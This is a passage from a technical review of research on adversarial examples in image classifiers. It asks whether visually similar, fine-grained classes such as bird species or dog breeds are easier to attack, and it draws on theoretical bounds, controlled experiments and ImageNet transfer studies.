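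Suppose instead that the attacker can change only background patches, each of which can move from 0 to −2. Changing 6 patches is enough to flip the classification for the similar pair. The attacker can't flip it for the dissimilar pair, because the 40 uninformative patches can supply only 80 of the 120 units needed.

This calculation depends on the cap on each patch's evidence. Without a cap, the attacker can make a single overwritten patch contribute as much evidence as they can produce. If they can shift that patch's evidence difference by more than 120, the label flips in both cases. Ordinary averaging has no built-in cap, although some defences against localized attacks impose one. The patches of a real BagNet also overlap, so overwriting one small square affects every patch that touches it.

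The patch argument is therefore stronger for localized attacks with capped evidence than for dense perturbations. Most experiments on fine-grained classifiers use dense perturbations, where the argument depends on the less certain assumption about uninformative patches.

### General theories and the place of class similarity

Several theories of adversarial examples do not involve patches. The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, concerns only the denominator of the L∞ formula, which for a linear classifier is the sum of the absolute weights. Similarity could still matter through the numerator, but the account does not predict how much.

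*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) comes closer to the fine-grained claim. It defines a quantity called distinguishability, which is small for difficult classification tasks. When distinguishability is small, any accurate classifier in the families the paper studies is vulnerable.

A linear classifier shows why such a result is plausible. Suppose that it labels two equally common classes without error, with average images μ₁ and μ₂. The distance of an image x from the boundary is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖, where w stands for the weights and b is a constant. Averaging over both classes gives

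average distance = w · (μ₁ − μ₂) / (2‖w‖) ≤ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / 2.

If the average images are close together, an accurate linear classifier cannot keep typical images far from its boundary. This reasoning needs no assumption about patches. A deep network is not linear in its input pixels, so the reasoning does not apply directly to them, but it does apply to the last layer of features, where most networks use a linear classifier. This fits Nakka and Salzmann's suggestion that what matters is how close the classes are in feature space.

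*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) dropped the restriction to particular families. It assumed that a smooth function generates every image from d normally distributed random numbers. Smooth here means that moving the random numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t.

In a space with many dimensions, most of the volume of a region lies near its edge. Most images must therefore lie near a class boundary, however the classifier draws it, unless one class takes up more than half the distribution. A perturbation of size 2L is enough to change the label of more than 80% of images. With L equal to 1, that is about a fifth of the size of a typical image when there are 100 random numbers, and about a fiftieth when there are 10,000.

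Their result depends on the number of classes K, though only weakly. For equally common classes, and if the generator describes the images exactly, the average distance to a boundary is at most

L · log(4π log K) / √(2 log K).

The ceiling is 1.57L for 10 classes, 1.29L for 200 and 1.20L for 1,000. Going from 10 classes to the 200 in a bird dataset lowers it by about 18%. The formula has no term for how similar the classes are, so it gives 200 bird species and 200 unrelated objects the same ceiling.

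Real networks are far less robust than the ceiling allows. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten broad classes such as trucks and frogs, the theory allows a quarter of the images to need a perturbation of up to 10% of the image's size. About 0.02% was enough for the two ordinary networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested, and about 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The ceiling cannot explain why these networks are so fragile, and a difference between similar and dissimilar classes could easily exist beneath it.

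For one network and one image, finer labels can make an untargeted attack easier but never harder. This follows from logic alone. If a network names bird species, we can also score it by family, counting an error only when it picks a species from the wrong family. Every perturbation that changes the family also changes the species, so the smallest perturbation that changes the species is never larger than the smallest one that changes the family. The size of the effect has to be measured, and the rule does not hold between two networks trained separately, one on species and one on families.

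### Distances between classes in pixels

If images of different classes were nearly identical, pixel by pixel, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues checked whether images are this similar by finding, for every training image, the closest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference at any single pixel value. Their data also included SVHN, a set of house number photographs.

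| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the classes are more than twice the attack limit apart. Yang and colleagues proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists when classes are separated this way. Their classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest one. If the classes are at least 2r apart, no perturbation smaller than r can bring the image closer to another class than to its own.

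The construction requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, so it shows that a robust classifier is possible but not how to train one. Yang and colleagues attributed the fragility of actual networks to training methods that generalize poorly or that produce networks whose outputs change too sharply as the input changes.

None of the four datasets is fine-grained. Restricted ImageNet has 257,748 training images in nine classes, or about 28,600 per class, roughly 22 times the ImageNet average. Each class must therefore combine many of the original ones, so similar ImageNet classes may well share a label.

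A fine-grained dataset would probably show large gaps as well, because this measure mostly reflects differences between photographs rather than between species. Two pictures of the same sparrow on different branches will differ strongly at some pixel, as will pictures of two different sparrows. If the gaps are large, narrow margins in a bird classifier come from the features it has learned, not from the images being too close together.

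### The case for general vulnerability

The main rival to the fine-grained argument is that a standard network is vulnerable between almost any two classes, so their similarity makes little practical difference. Results on broad classes support this. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 that reached 93.8% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under an attack limited to 0.031, about 8/255. Engstrom and colleagues also had near-total success with random target classes on ImageNet.

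Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They considered all the inputs a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9, including inputs a person would not recognize as anything. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident. They then counted the directions in which the samples vary substantially.

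CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and the region that a standard network assigned to a class spanned about 3,060 dimensions. Natural images of a class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the region spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, which matches images with captions, gave similar results, and its region for a string of random letters was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

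If the region for every class fills nearly the whole space of images, every image must be close to every class. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise for a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid gains removes one direction in which the point has to travel. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, they report that the squared distance drops from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

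Even a squared distance of 50 is far more than an attacker normally needs. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3. The toy model therefore explains why every class is relatively near, but not why real attacks succeed at such small distances.

The experiments are more persuasive. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, and random noise lay further from those regions. In the most robust networks, the number of dimensions fell to about 250, still more than ten times the figure for natural images. The sampling method may account for some of this pattern. When noise needs only a slight change to enter a region, the samples are still almost pure noise and vary in almost every direction, so a short distance by itself produces a high dimension count.

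Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances from natural images for the truck class and found that these closely tracked the distances from noise. But their comparison was between networks, not between similar and dissimilar classes. The rival view and the fine-grained claim could both be true if every class is close to a photograph of a cat and the dog region is closer still. The main disagreement would then be over how much the extra closeness matters at realistic limits.

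A second version of the rival view concerns what networks learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f of an image x that returns a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a network will learn non-robust ones if they help, even if people cannot see them.

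To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabeled the image with that class. Nearly every label in the new dataset looks wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unperturbed images with their true labels.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
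|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because the trained network scored far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned the visible features would call real dogs cats and score badly, so the perturbations must have carried information that also applies to ordinary images. Although these broad classes have plenty of visible differences, the standard network had learned features that a small perturbation could reverse.

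In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (*Distill*, 2019), Nakkiran objected that not all adversarial examples work this way. He designed perturbations that fool one network while ten others still classify the image correctly. They succeeded 98.6% of the time on the network under attack but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on these images with their new labels reached only 2.5% accuracy on the true labels, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that non-robust features explain every adversarial example, and that perturbations without useful features failed to transfer, as expected under their account.

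Nakkiran also built a task with about the most dissimilar classes possible: all-black images and all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 at every pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. To fit the wrong labels, the network's output had to change sharply between very similar images. Fine-grained datasets may be prone to the same problem, because labels that require an expert are easier to get wrong. Classifiers trained on them could then be more vulnerable for a reason unrelated to patches or narrow margins.

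The non-robust-features account also allows a calculation in which similarity makes no difference. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes whose features follow normal distributions, and the version here uses two features. The first feature is large and visible, with averages of +1 and −1 for the two classes and a standard deviation of 1. The second is tiny but reliable, with averages of +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, so it gives the second feature 1,000 times the weight of the first. A typical example lies 0.101 from the decision boundary.

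If the classes are made similar by removing the difference in the visible feature, the distance barely changes, to 0.100, because the classifier hardly used that feature. A classifier restricted to the visible feature would put a typical example of the dissimilar classes at a distance of 1, although it would be right only 84% of the time. It could not separate the similar classes at all. On this account, similarity would barely affect an ordinary network but would begin to matter once adversarial training had forced the network to rely on features that people can see.

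## Controlled comparisons of similar and dissimilar classes

The direct way to test how much class similarity matters is to train the same kind of network on similar classes and on dissimilar ones, then measure how much an attacker must change an image to fool each network. Cui and colleagues did this in 2019, in the last of several experiments with their granularity score.

### Three sets of 50 birds

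The score they used depends on ranks. A network pretrained on ImageNet turns each image into a list of features, and the most central image of each class stands for that class. For a given image, sort the classes by how far their central images are from it, and let R be the position of the image's own class in that list. With k classes, the granularity is

G = 1 − k/(k − 1) × (average of 1 − 1/R).

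G is 1 if every image lies closest to its own class and 0 if every image lies farthest from it. An image that lies closer to exactly one wrong class than to its own contributes only 1/2 instead of 1. Cui and colleagues preferred this measure to four others after a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes that form 20 broad groups of five. As they split the groups into their separate classes, the score fell steadily and with little noise.

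For a pair of classes, the formula reduces to the share of images that lie closer to their own class than to the other. Cui and colleagues computed this for every pair of species in CUB-200 and built two subsets of 50 species. For the dissimilar subset, they started with the pair that was easiest to separate and kept adding the species that was, on average, easiest to separate from those already chosen. For the similar subset, they started with 20 species from the pairs that were hardest to separate, to include several clusters such as sparrows and warblers, and then kept adding the species closest to any single species already chosen. They chose a third subset at random.

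The similar subset therefore consists of clusters in which nearly every species closely resembles at least one other. A random subset separates most of these pairs, because a species' closest lookalike has only about a one in four chance of being among the other 49. For dissimilar species, Cui and colleagues found 46 in CUB-200 that together were no more fine-grained than CIFAR-10, whose classes include frogs and trucks.

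They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each subset and attacked it with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. With up to 50 steps per image, the attack always succeeded, and they averaged the L2 size of the perturbation relative to the size of the image. They then limited the attack to five steps and recorded the remaining accuracy.

| Subset of CUB-200 | Average relative perturbation | Accuracy after five steps |
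|---|---|---|
| Similar species | 0.0095 | 1.07% |
| Random species | 0.0159 | 3.74% |
| Dissimilar species | 0.0216 | 6.94% |

The dissimilar species needed 2.3 times as much perturbation as the similar ones, and the random subset fell in between. This is the clearest evidence that similar classes are easier to attack. The comparison used the same number of classes, network type, pretraining and general subject throughout.

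The accuracy column is less informative because accuracy had collapsed for all three networks. Each subset has about 1,450 test images, and the networks still classified only about 16, 54 and 100 of them correctly. The five-step cap also limits DeepFool's search but not how much it may change the image, so these percentages do not measure robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit.

The difference would probably disappear at the perturbation limits that most studies use. If a typical pixel value is 128 on the scale of 0 to 255, the average perturbations change each pixel by about 1.2 steps for the similar species and 2.8 for the dissimilar ones. Both are well within a limit of 8/255.

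### What the bird experiment leaves open

The similar species are also harder to classify without an attack. In a separate experiment on seven datasets, Cui and colleagues trained only the final classifier on top of a fixed network, and accuracy was much lower on the similar subsets. Their attack results omit accuracy on clean images, so some of the gap between 1.07% and 6.94% may come from photographs the network already misclassified.

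The same problem affects the perturbation sizes, though less obviously. DeepFool moves an image away from whatever label the network gives it, right or wrong. Misclassified photographs tend to lie near a boundary, so a subset with more of them will have a smaller average perturbation. Averaging only over correctly classified photographs would be fairer and easy to do. Accuracy and perturbation size would still be partly linked, since a narrow margin produces both ordinary mistakes and easy attacks.

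The design is also somewhat circular. Cui and colleagues measured similarity with the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, then attacked a ResNet-50 that had started from the same pretraining, so they had in effect picked species that were hard to separate with this network. The link between closeness in the network's features and closeness to the boundary in pixels is still informative, because a network can respond more or less steeply to its input. But other species might be similar in a different network's features, and the experiment does not show whether the same 50 would be fragile for that network.

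The experiment does not vary how local the network's evidence is. A ResNet-50 that relied on beaks and one that relied on the whole bird could both give these results if similar species had similar features. The patch model from the previous section does not help decide between these explanations, because it can produce any ratio between 1 and 12 depending on how strongly the uninformative patches respond.

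Each figure comes from a single subset, with no reported spread over repeated runs. The figure of 2.3 comes from one convolutional architecture and one set of birds, and there appears to be no published replication on a model from 2025 or 2026.

### The same cats among other classes

The bird subsets contain different photographs, and some species may be harder to attack regardless of which others are in the subset, for example because of their plumage or typical background. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, avoided this problem by keeping one class and changing the other four. They trained two networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images, one with the cat class and four other animal classes, and the other with the cat class and the four vehicle classes. The cat class had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second.

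Both tasks used the same cat pictures, so the difficulty of those pictures cannot explain the reversal. In the second task, each vehicle class could be confused with three other vehicle classes, while the cat class had no similar class. Lee and colleagues also paired the bird class with deer, horses and trucks in turn. In both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, accuracy on birds rose with the distance between the two classes.

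A model of two classes whose features follow normal distributions helps explain why similar classes are more vulnerable to attack. Suppose the class averages lie 2h apart along every coordinate, and an attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε. For the best linear classifier, the error under attack equals the error on clean data if each class average were moved ε towards the other along every coordinate. With ε at 0.03, classes with h = 0.3 keep nine tenths of their separation, while classes with h = 0.04 keep only a quarter.

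This design is stronger than the bird experiment because it holds the images fixed, but weaker because its classes are broad, and a cat and a dog differ far more than two warblers do. It also covers mainly adversarially trained networks, which are harder to attack, so differences between classes can appear.

Without such a control, class differences in robustness are hard to interpret. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, reported robust accuracy for each CIFAR-10 class under a PGD attack. Their adversarially trained network kept 71.6% accuracy on cars and 25.3% on cats. Averaging their figures gives 66% for the four vehicles and 43% for the six animals. Each animal has more similar classes in the dataset, which fits the similarity argument, but animals also bend and hide in ways that vehicles do not. Tian and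 colleagues also found that changing the background could make the most vulnerable class more robust.

They also recorded which wrong classes the networks predicted on six datasets. When the networks mistook one class for another, they usually made the reverse mistake too, and the two classes were similar in shape or belonged to the same broad group. Among house numbers, the networks often confused sixes and eights. In STL-10, another set of ten animal and vehicle classes, attacks almost never caused a dog to be classified as a truck.

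### Merging the labels of one network

Another way to keep the images fixed is to leave the network unchanged as well and change only what counts as an error, for example by accepting any breed of dog as a correct answer for a beagle. As the previous section explained, merging labels in this way can never lower robust accuracy, so the size of any rise is informative only when compared with the rise that an arbitrary merging would produce.

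In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks on the 100 fine labels of CIFAR-100 and scored them on both those labels and the 20 broad groups. They also designed an attack that targets classes outside the image's true group. It tries each of the 95 classes in the other groups and stops when one succeeds. The perturbation limit in the table is 8/255.

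| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean: fine / broad | Ordinary untargeted attack: fine / broad | Attack aimed at other groups: broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2% / 82.6% | 0.01% / 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 58.6% / 69.8% | 21.4% / 37.8% | 24.6% |
| TRADES | 57.1% / 67.7% | 26.7% / 41.5% | 30.0% |

Under the ordinary attack, the undefended network gave nearly every image the wrong fine label, but a quarter of its answers were still in the right group. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly over the other 99 classes, only four in 99 would have been in the right group. Attacked images therefore tend to be misclassified into similar classes.

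Attacks could still cross the boundary between groups. The untargeted attack only has to raise the loss on the true label, with no added reward for changing the prediction from pine to truck. When Ma and colleagues aimed at other groups, the undefended network's accuracy fell from 24.9% to zero. At 8/255, the network failed equally at both levels of detail.

For the adversarially trained network, merging seemed to gain 16 percentage points under the ordinary attack, but only about 3 remained when the attack aimed at other groups. The true gap could be larger, because Ma and colleagues tried 95 targets per image to cross between groups but made no comparable effort against the fine labels. The 3-point difference is also only about twice the sampling error, since they ran the aimed attack on a sample of 1,000 images and the ordinary attack on all 10,000. The results suggest that fine distinctions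 are somewhat more fragile in robust networks, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The results of the 20-step attack are identical for limits of 4/255 and 8/255, which is almost certainly wrong, although the results of attacks with 50 to 200 steps at 8/255 agree with the values above. Ma and colleagues also report that 36.8% of the undefended network's errors under attack stayed within the right group, while the accuracies imply about 25%. Both figures are far above chance. The accuracies also imply that about 35% of the network's errors on clean images stayed within the right group, so errors under attack were no more concentrated among similar classes than ordinary errors were.

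Ma and colleagues proposed protecting the distinctions between broad classes by using one network to identify which of 20 groups an image belongs to and 20 small networks to identify the class within each group. Under their strongest targeted attack, this raised accuracy from 24.0% to 24.4% with adversarial training and from 28.8% to 28.9% with TRADES. They describe the improvement as significant, but on 1,000 images it amounts to four more correct classifications and one more, respectively. The separate network did not make the broad classes noticeably harder to attack, though the smaller size of the individual networks may have limited the gain.

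### Attacks on two-stage classifiers

If a classifier first picks a broad category and then passes the image to a specialist, each decision can be attacked separately. Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, built such a system from VGG-16 networks. The first stage sorted images into eight categories, including birds, dogs, vehicles and clothes. A specialist for each category then chose among that category's finer classes. The eight categories contained 393 finer classes in total, all taken from ImageNet.

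DeepFool needed an average relative perturbation of 0.0045 to change the broad category and 0.0020 to change the fine class. PGD needed 0.0262 and 0.0078, though it changed the broad category of every image and the fine class of only 95.7%. The ratio of broad-category to fine-class perturbation for DeepFool, 2.25, happens to be almost the same as the ratio between the bird subsets.

That agreement is probably a coincidence, since the two experiments vary different things. Here, the broad stage had eight classes while the specialists averaged 49, and a network with more classes has more boundaries for an attacker to cross. The broad classifier was also more accurate, at 96%, compared with 78% to 90% for the specialists. Both differences would make the fine stage easier to attack even if its classes were no more similar to one another. Still, the result extends the pattern from birds to a wider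 range of ImageNet classes, with images that went through both stages.

Heidarizadeh and colleagues also designed an attack based on relevance maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a class score. The attack lowers the relevance of pixels that support the current label and raises the relevance of those that support the closest competing label. In one example, it changed "vehicle" to "clothes" by shifting the network's reliance from a car to the person inside. In another, the label changed from "bunting" to "jay" as relevance moved from the eye and body to the beak and tail feathers.

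Both examples fit the idea that labels change when the evidence in a few regions changes, and the car example shows that this can happen between very different classes. But the attack was designed to move relevance between regions, so these examples don't show whether ordinary attacks change labels this way. DeepFool's perturbation for the same car was scattered over the image.

### Training on finer labels

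All the comparisons so far suggest that fine distinctions are more fragile. But there is evidence that learning them can make a network's broad distinctions more robust, so it may help to train a network on finer distinctions than it needs.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple case. The data form k clusters in d-dimensional space. The cluster centres are vectors of length √d at right angles to one another, and the points scatter randomly around them. Some clusters belong to broad class A and the rest to broad class B. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to predict either the broad class or the cluster. In the second case, adding up the cluster probabilities within each broad class gives the broad prediction.

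With broad labels only, each unit in the network learns roughly the sum of all the cluster centres in its class. This works perfectly on clean data but gives the attacker a shortcut. Suppose that class A has K clusters with centres μ₁ to μ_K, and the input sits exactly at μ₁. The unit's response is the product of the summed centres with μ₁, which is d. The attacker subtracts a small part, 1/K, of every centre:

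δ = −(1/K) (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_K).

Each of the K terms lowers the response by d/K, so the total falls to zero. Because the centres are at right angles, δ has a length of only √(d/K), which with 25 clusters is a fifth of the length of a single centre. A unit that has learned μ₁ alone doesn't respond to the other centres, so the attacker has to remove the whole of μ₁, which takes a perturbation of length √d.

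Features absent from the input cause nearly all the damage in the averaged network, much as uninformative patches caused most of the damage in the patch calculation.

Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent on cluster labels finds the separate centres, and that the resulting classifier for the broad classes withstands perturbations of the order of √d instead of √(d/k). They also constructed a network that classifies every cluster correctly but is as fragile as one that averages the centres. Finer labels therefore do not guarantee robustness, and the benefit depends on which of many accurate solutions gradient descent reaches.

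In experiments with ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 was divided into two groups, its first five classes and its last five. Under PGD attacks, networks trained on all ten labels kept more accuracy at telling the two groups apart than networks trained on only the two group labels. The same happened when handwritten digits were divided into odd and even. All of these networks were trained in the ordinary way, without attacked images.

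The choice of groups affects how many fine distinctions the broad task requires. In the usual order of CIFAR-10, the first five classes are aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the last five are dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. This split separates cats from dogs and cars from trucks, so the broad task includes several of the hardest fine distinctions in the dataset. A network that learns these distinctions separately is learning something the broad task requires anyway. A natural grouping, such as birds against mammals, would require far fewer of them.

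Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) found in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* that how fine classes are grouped into broad ones considerably affects accuracy on clean images. They call a task redundant when learning the fine labels requires many boundaries that aren't needed for the broad task. When cats and dogs formed one group and cars and trucks the other, a small network trained on the fine labels never did better on the broad task than one trained on the broad labels. Fine labels consistently helped with a mixed grouping that had low redundancy, but at intermediate redundancy they helped only when there were few training images. Convolutional networks also gained more from fine labels under mixed groupings, although the largest one tested, AlexNet, behaved less predictably.

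Their explanation starts from the training loss. The probability that a network gives to "beagle" is the probability it gives to "dog" multiplied by the probability of "beagle" given that the image shows a dog. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the product becomes a sum:

fine loss = broad loss + loss within the broad class.

If a network assigns a beagle image a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.45 for "beagle", the cross-entropy loss is about 0.11 for recognizing a dog and 0.69 for identifying the breed. Training then mostly pushes the network to identify the breed. This can produce better features for recognizing dogs, or it can use up capacity that the broad task needed.

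These experiments did not include attacks, so they cannot show how grouping classes affects adversarial robustness. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) cannot show this either, because it tested robustness to a change in the kind of photographs. Pretraining on all 1,000 ImageNet classes gave the best results. Merging them into 232 classes made the results only slightly worse, merging further to 37 caused no additional loss, and noticeable harm appeared only at 17. If adversarial robustness behaves similarly, most of the benefit of fine labels would come from fairly coarse distinctions, not from distinctions between similar classes such as terrier breeds.

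This is consistent with the fine labels themselves being fragile. The theorem of Li and colleagues is about the broad label, and it assumes that all clusters are equally far apart, so no cluster has a close rival, whereas real terriers do. Suppose that a network trained only on "dog" and "cat" has its boundary at a distance of 1 from a terrier photograph. Training on breeds might move the boundary with cats out to 3 and add a new one, with another terrier breed, at 0.5. An attacker who wants the label "cat" would then need three times as much perturbation as before, while one who will accept any wrong label would need half as much.

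## Which wrong labels attacked ImageNet images receive

If an image's nearest decision boundaries are with similar classes, an untargeted attack should make a model label most dog images as other dog breeds. Ozbulak and colleagues tested this on ImageNet in 2021.

The study used five CNNs, ranging from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, and two vision transformers. It kept only the 19,025 test images that all seven networks classified correctly, 38% of the total. Each image was attacked on one network at a time, using PGD with a large perturbation limit of 38/255 and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the labels given by the other six networks were recorded. This produced 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a second network.

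In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the second network's top five for the unaltered image. The true class takes first place, so only four wrong labels qualify, and a wrong label drawn at random would be one of them 0.4% of the time. (The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717, which would be 74.6%. The table's 71.1% is more likely to be right, since it agrees with the separate figures of 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini-Wagner.)

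Ozbulak and colleagues also counted how often the wrong label stayed within the same group of classes. The groups come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by meaning and supplies ImageNet's classes. Even random wrong labels would often stay within a large group, so the table also shows the share expected by chance, which is the number of other classes in the group divided by 999.

| Group of the original image | Classes | Wrong label in same group | Expected by chance |
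|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Canine images most often receive a wrong label from their own group, but felines exceed chance by a much larger factor, about 43 compared with 6.6 for canines. Comparing canines with devices is more informative because the two groups are almost the same size. Attacked canine images usually receive another canine label, while two thirds of attacked device images receive a label from outside their group. Mechanisms barely exceed chance, probably because they share a function rather than an appearance.

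In the same data, only 10.7% of attacked artefact images received a label outside the artefact group, so at most 10.7% can have been labelled as dogs. This rules out another explanation for the canine figure, that networks tend to label any image as a dog when an attack makes them misclassify it.

Attacked images tend to be misclassified into similar classes, and this holds for both attacks and all seven networks. The canine share ranges from 80.2% for SqueezeNet to 91.0% for DenseNet-121, with the two transformers in between at 85.7% and 88.4%.

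### Whether attacks succeed more often on dogs

The same table provides a check on whether fine-grained classes are easier to attack. Each image could produce at most 84 adversarial examples (7 networks to attack × 6 others to test on × 2 attacks), so the number of examples per source image gives a rough success rate for each group. The last column shows how many of the group's ImageNet test images (50 per class) passed the initial filter.

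| Group | Adversarial examples per image | Images that all seven networks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Beverages | 30.7 | 20% |
| Geological formations | 26.1 | 28% |
| Canines | 21.3 | 38% |
| All classes | 15.2 | 38% |
| Devices | 12.9 | 30% |
| Felines | 12.2 | 49% |
| Birds | 11.6 | 66% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 10.6 | 41% |

Dog images fit the claim that attacks succeed more often on fine-grained classes, producing 21.3 adversarial examples per image compared with 14.3 for all other classes combined. Images of birds, felines and wheeled vehicles do not fit the claim, because they produced fewer than average even though most of their wrong labels came from their own group. Beverage images produced the most, but only 13.5% of their wrong labels were other beverages.

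The last column suggests a partial explanation. Groups that the networks classified less accurately without an attack, such as beverages, tended to be easy to attack, while birds were easy to classify and hard to attack. Devices are an exception, so the relationship is loose. ImageNet's birds include flamingos and storks, which differ from each other far more than the sparrows and warblers in CUB-200 do, so "bird" is probably not a very fine-grained group here. Vulnerability seems to depend on how narrow the margins between classes are, and belonging to a large family of related classes is only a rough guide to that.

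These rates also depend on how the team ran the attacks, which *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) describes. For each image, the team picked a random target class and perturbed the image towards it, trying up to five targets if the attack failed. After every step, they checked how the other six networks labelled the image, and they saved the version with the smallest perturbation that changed a label.

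Wrong labels close to the correct one are more surprising because the attacks' targets were random. An attack might push a beagle towards "teapot" on one network, only for another network to label the image as a different hound. Perhaps only the part of the perturbation that weakens the evidence for "beagle" transfers, and not the part that builds evidence for "teapot". But saving the smallest successful perturbation makes nearby labels less surprising, because it selects images that have only just crossed a boundary, and the nearest boundary usually belongs to a similar class.

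Within the limit of 38/255, plain noise or a change of contrast also changed the label of 9,615 source images, about half of the total, on at least one network. Attacks on these images transferred much more often than attacks on the rest. A third attack, which adds momentum to the repeated gradient steps, produced 535,775 transferred examples from the same images, nearly twice as many as the other two together. The later study of wrong labels left that attack out, and including it could have changed the rates for every group.

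Results from small groups of images warrant particular caution. Ozbulak and colleagues found that transfer success could differ by up to 12.5% between random samples of 1,000 images. The feline figures come from 319 images and the beverage figures from only 40.

### How far different attacks move the label

Some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, while others continue past that point. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, by Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, compares seven attacks on four CNNs, using 10,000 images that the networks had classified correctly, and proposes three measures of how much an attack changes a network's prediction.

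The simplest measure uses the original label's rank. For a given K, an attack counts as successful only if the original label drops out of the network's top K. DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place in the 10,000 images, and it almost always swapped the top two labels. Mopuri and colleagues combined the results for different values of K into one score, which is higher when the original label falls further. DeepFool scored 0.02 on all four networks, and PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83.

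Another measure uses the meanings of the two labels. It relies on Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on where two words branch apart in WordNet:

similarity = 2 × (depth of lowest shared ancestor) / (depth of word 1 + depth of word 2).

For example, if two classes are each eight levels deep and their deepest shared ancestor is at level six, their similarity is 12/16, or 0.75. An attack counts as successful only if the similarity between the old and new labels is below 0.7, which is true of about 95% of all pairs of ImageNet classes.

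The remaining measure uses the network's own view of which classes look alike. If w_i and w_j are the weights that the last layer uses for classes i and j, their similarity is

w_i · w_j / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖).

This score equals 1 when the network uses exactly the same features to identify both classes. The threshold is 0.1 because about 95% of class pairs score below it.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack generally kept the new label closest in meaning to the old one, though a larger step size in Carlini-Wagner moved the label further and distorted the image more. Universal perturbations, which apply a single pattern to every image, moved the label furthest. They tended to push images of all kinds into a few classes. With one such pattern, GoogLeNet assigned 50,000 images to only 17% of the classes.

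DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which are far apart in WordNet but have similar bumpy surfaces. The network also confused yurts with alps, and eggnog with the mixing bowls it often appears in. These errors are serious in terms of meaning, but a classifier that relies on shared patches would be expected to make them. Counting errors within WordNet groups therefore misses some of the confusions that the patch explanation predicts.

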